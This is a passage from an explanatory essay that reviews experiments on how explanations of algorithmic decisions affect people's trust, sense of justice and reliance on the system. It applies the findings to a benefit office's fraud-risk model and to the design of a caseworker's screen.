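- statistics on how people in the same categories had fared

Participants worried that the decisions were arbitrary, that they generalised from other people and that they denied the person dignity. The style of explanation affected how just participants rated the decisions mainly when the same participant saw several styles and could compare them. When participants saw only one style, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanation. A claimant normally gets only one letter, so by this evidence the choice between a balance sheet and counterfactuals may affect her sense of justice less than the office's decision to stop her money.

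The type of decision also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 American experiment in which people thought algorithms were about as fair as human managers at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Some found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. Judging whether a claimant is honest seems closer to hiring than to scheduling.

People also condemn others for reasoning in this way. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, used questions such as whether a man or a woman who has performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor. If more doctors are men, the Bayesian answer is the man. Participants considered a person who gave this answer less moral and less intelligent, shared less money with them, and even paid to punish them. Yet participants made the same judgement when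 they answered the question themselves.

This is direct evidence about Bayesian judgements, though not about explanations or computers. However, Medical Xpress (2019) reports that participants did not criticise such judgements about whether someone was a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Accusing someone of fraud is more serious than guessing their job, but Cao and colleagues did not test any similar accusation.

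The benefit office avoids the most obvious version of this problem by using the same prior for everyone. If it used 5 percent in one district and 2.2 percent in another, it would hold a claim from the first district and pay a claim from the second with the same three findings. An explanation that listed the priors would show this difference, and understanding it would probably make the claimant in the first district angrier.

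### Why trust might rise or fall

These experiments suggest several reasons why an explanation might change trust, but the results of most experiments are consistent with more than one reason. An office could distinguish between the reasons by comparing versions of its letter and asking readers about their trust and understanding.

| Possible reason | Comparison | Expected result if the reason is right |
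|---|---|---|
| The decision violated expectations | Letters with and without reasons, for both paid and held claims | Reasons affect trust mainly when the office holds the claim |
| Too much information | The same reasons with and without likelihood ratios | The ratios lower both understanding and trust |
| Readers value effort or respect | Real reasons, "applicable regulations" and no reasons | The empty reason raises trust almost as much as the real ones |
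| The explanation exposes the model's limits | Reasons from the original model and from the one that includes moving house | Readers who have recently moved trust the original model less |

The last two comparisons should use volunteers and invented claims, because a real claimant is entitled to real reasons and to the better model. The volunteers should include people who claim benefits.

The reasons in the table also differ in whether the change in trust is deserved. If trust falls because the letter is confusing, the office should rewrite it, but if the letter has exposed a fault in the model, the office should correct the model. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that an interpretable model can create distrust as well as trust, and distrust is appropriate when the model is bad.

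Trust can also rise for poor reasons. In the loan-approval game in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), players often treated "understandable" decisions as fair. The office's original letter is easy to understand, but a claimant who notices that it counts her house move twice should trust it less. An office that chose its letters by trust ratings would count her reaction against the letter, and might remove the sentence that let her find the mistake.

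## Whether people then rely on the system when it is right

A claimant who distrusts the system can only appeal, but a caseworker can overrule it, and a doctor can reject a suggested diagnosis. For people with this power, more trust is good only if it leads them to accept advice that is better than their own judgement.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail at this in two ways:

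| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The caseworker rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers usually measure under-reliance and over-reliance separately. *From Text to Trust* (2025), for example, defines under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations that people reject, and over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that they follow. The two rates need to be read together, because someone who accepts every recommendation has an under-reliance rate of zero.

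It is harder to say when advice about the benefit claim is right. The system recommends a hold at 32 percent, and about two in three of the claims it holds on these findings will turn out to be honest. But paying these claims would cost the office 304 euros more on average than holding them. A caseworker who overrules the system and pays an honest claim may therefore just have been lucky. She has a good reason to overrule it only if she has information the system lacks. Most experiments avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers and counting the correct responses.

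### Confidence scores and income guesses

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether Americans in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess in each of 40 cases and then decided whether to use the model's answer instead. Their guesses were right 65 percent of the time and the model's 75 percent. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

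Participants who saw these confidence scores used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Those who did not see the scores used the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores helped people decide when to trust the model, but they did not make the final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so when a low score led them to rely on their own judgement, they did no better than the model.

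In a second experiment, a bar chart replaced the confidence score. It used Shapley values to show how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, much like the benefit office's balance sheet. The chart did not improve people's accuracy or their choice of when to trust the model. But only nine people saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### A model no better than its users

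Several earlier experiments reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the model alone did better than people working with it. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, the model 87 percent and the two together 75 percent. In such experiments, anything that made people accept more of the model's advice would have looked helpful.

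Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Most participants saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88 percent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

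On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised people's accuracy by about 5 percent when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tested an "adaptive" explanation, which gave evidence for both answers when the model was unsure. People became less likely to agree with recommendations the model was unsure about, but they were no more accurate overall. Even so, 70 percent of people who saw an expert-written version for the beer reviews found the model's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score. Ratings of usefulness, like ratings of trust, are a poor guide to whether people make better decisions.

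### One bedroom and three bathrooms

A faithful explanation can also distract people from a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. One group saw only the model's predictions, while the other saw the same predictions along with the model's formula, including how much each fact added to the price.

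In the first experiment, people who saw a formula with only two facts were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. For ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. All groups overestimated the price, but people who could see the formula corrected the model less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

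The other two experiments suggest that the formula made people worse at correcting the model because they were probably too busy with the numbers to notice the strange apartment. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, the formula no longer had this effect. In the last experiment, participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and the formula again made no significant difference.

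This should worry an office that plans to show caseworkers a balance sheet with many figures in decibans, because checking the arithmetic may leave them less attention for the claimant's circumstances. But the participants were members of the public with no training in valuing apartments, and caseworkers who read the same display every day might do better.

### Longer answers and more confident readers

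Language models can turn a balance sheet into fluent prose, but that fluency creates a new problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The participants could not see the model's confidence, so they had to rely on its explanation.

The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, but people who read the standard explanations scored 59 to 60 percent.

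Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. Readers of long explanations scored 54 percent, and people who saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" scored 57 percent, which was not a reliable difference. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not.

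The language models in that study are now old, but newer experiments have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. People who also read a neutrally worded explanation followed the predictions more often than those who saw only the prediction, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, but they slowed people down.

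*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives separate figures for right and wrong advice:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Corrected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The explanations improved decisions overall, mainly by leading people to accept more correct advice, but they did not help people catch more mistakes.

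People can also under-rely on a system while becoming more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants heard that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, but their accuracy rose to only 49.8 percent after they saw its answer. An explanation then raised their confidence, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent.

Fluent text does not always have an effect. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance when they predicted incomes or reoffending.

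### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

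Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one study, people classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people only 55 percent, and together they reached 69 percent. People who are good at a task may also be better at noticing when the AI's advice is wrong.

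Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone.

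That result is more favorable to explanations, but it does not show that they improve appropriate reliance. If the AI is more accurate than the person, an explanation that makes her accept all of its answers will also improve her results. The analysis was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a more specific reason for hope. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and checked whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations but not the correct answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both, people and AI together did better by 0.30, although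 this estimate came from only 24 results and its range of uncertainty included zero.

None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so something else could account for the difference. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave everyone feedback after each answer. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

### What an explanation could add

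If an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts and outcomes occurs and always takes the best action. If she sees information V, her expected score is

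R(V) = sum over v of P(v) × max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]

Here v is what she might observe, a is an action, s is the truth and u(a, s) is the score for taking that action when s is true. The expected value of information compares two such scores. Nobody with the same information can do better on average, so R(V) is a ceiling for real people. Three comparisons follow:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
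| Theoretical value | Ideal score using the facts of the case, minus ideal score using none |
| Complementary value | Ideal score using the facts, minus ideal score using only people's decisions made without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | People's actual score with the explanation, minus their actual score without it |

Without looking at any findings, the benefit office would do best to pay every claim, at an average loss of 100 euros. Using its three findings perfectly, it would lose 66.70 euros, so their theoretical value is 33.30 euros per claim. If caseworkers who see only the recommendation already reduce the loss to 70 euros, even the best explanation of these findings could save only another 3.30 euros per claim, unless it helped caseworkers use something else they knew.

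The ideal decision-maker herself gains nothing from an explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

R(facts, prediction, explanation) = R(facts, prediction)

because a program computes the explanation from the facts and the prediction, so it contains no further news about the case. Someone who knows the three findings and the office's tables can work out every line of the balance sheet. Real caseworkers usually cannot, and an explanation may help them for exactly that reason. Anyone who expects an explanation to improve decisions should therefore be able to say what people are failing to notice or calculate without it.

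The proof assumes that the decision-maker can see the facts, but a caseworker who sees only "32 percent" cannot. Two different sets of findings produce that figure in the office's model. The claimant had an address mismatch, a new bank account and a matching employer record. An address mismatch, an old account and an employer record that does not match would give the same combined likelihood ratio, 6 × 0.5 × 3 = 9.

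Suppose the caseworker knows that the person has recently moved. In the network that includes moving house, the probability of fraud is then 5 percent for the first set of findings and 24 percent for the second. She should pay the first claim and hold the second, but she cannot tell from the number 32 which one she has. An explanation is useful here, although a plain list of the findings would work as well as a balance sheet.

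Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. For the beer and book reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. The effects of these explanations on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. The researchers argue that experimenters could have predicted this from a small pilot without explanations.

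In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, which people did badly by themselves, highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights cannot have taught anyone which words matter, so much of the benefit probably came from people following the more accurate model more often. Measuring whether decisions improved therefore doesn't show whether anyone understood the explanation.

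### Designs against over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Evaluative AI, which withholds the recommendation, belongs to the first group. In Le and colleagues' experiment, it reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance.

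Asking people for their own judgement first is simpler, and the apartment experiments suggest that it helps them notice unusual cases. It can also make them stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence people had in their first answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by 42 percent. A caseworker who had already written "clearly fraud" might ignore a correct recommendation to pay.

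A warning that the case is outside the model's range worked well for the apartment with three bathrooms, but the researchers had chosen that apartment and knew what was wrong with it. A real system has to detect the problem itself, and the conflict measure for Bayesian networks does not flag the benefit claim. The office can still print a fixed warning about what the model leaves out, since that requires no detection.

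Explanations may also work better when they make advice easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the advice became easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In another experiment, explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. A link to the register entry might therefore help a caseworker more than another sentence about the address.

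Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation must let people verify the answer. The system's overall accuracy rate doesn't show whether it is right in the case at hand, but knowing the rate may still help people decide when to use their own knowledge. Both sides could be right about different caseworkers. A caseworker who can look up the address needs the link, while one who knows the claimant has moved mainly needs to know that the system lacks that information.

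*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving users supporting explanations when their trust is low, to reduce under-reliance. This would suit a caseworker who dismisses good advice out of habit. But a caseworker who distrusts the 32 percent because she knows about the move should not get an argument for accepting it.

### The caseworker's screen

A caseworker who sees "32 percent: hold" may mistake the number for a confidence score, which participants in these experiments could not do. A confidence score that low would normally mean that the system is probably wrong. Here 32 percent means that the claim is probably honest, and the system still recommends a hold because the number is above the 20 percent threshold. If she isn't shown the threshold, she might overrule the system simply because 32 is less than 50.

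Even if she reads the number correctly, following it is not always best. Suppose the address and the bank account overlap as they do in the network that includes moving house, but the office still uses its original model. Of every 10,000 claims, 376 would have the same three findings as this claimant's and receive an estimate of 32 percent. The table compares the consequences of three ways of handling them.

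| What caseworkers do | Fraudulent claims paid | Honest claims held | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation to hold | 0 | 304 | 152,000 euros |
| Pay half the claims, chosen at random | 36 | 152 | 148,000 euros |
| Pay people who have recently moved and hold the rest | 14 | 30 | 44,000 euros |

Following the system less often barely helps unless caseworkers know which claims to release. A fluent explanation of the hold could push them towards the first row. An explanation that leads them to ask claimants about a recent move could bring them to the third row, as long as the claimants answer truthfully.

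The screen should therefore show the findings first and ask the caseworker whether she knows of an innocent reason for them. After she answers, it can show the estimate, the threshold and a short balance sheet in words, with the decibans available on request. It should display the note "This estimate does not take account of a recent move" beside the address and the bank account. The office should also add moving house to the model, because a busy caseworker will sometimes forget to ask.

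Caseworkers also need feedback on both held and paid claims. The office needs to investigate paid claims at random to check calibration, and these investigations would also show caseworkers when they were wrong to overrule the system.

None of the experiments tested a screen like this on caseworkers, so the office should compare it with one that shows only the recommendation, the estimate and the threshold. How often caseworkers agree with the system would be a poor measure of success, because paying half the claims at random could produce the same rate of agreement as paying the right half. The office should instead investigate a random sample of claims from each group and compare the total losses.
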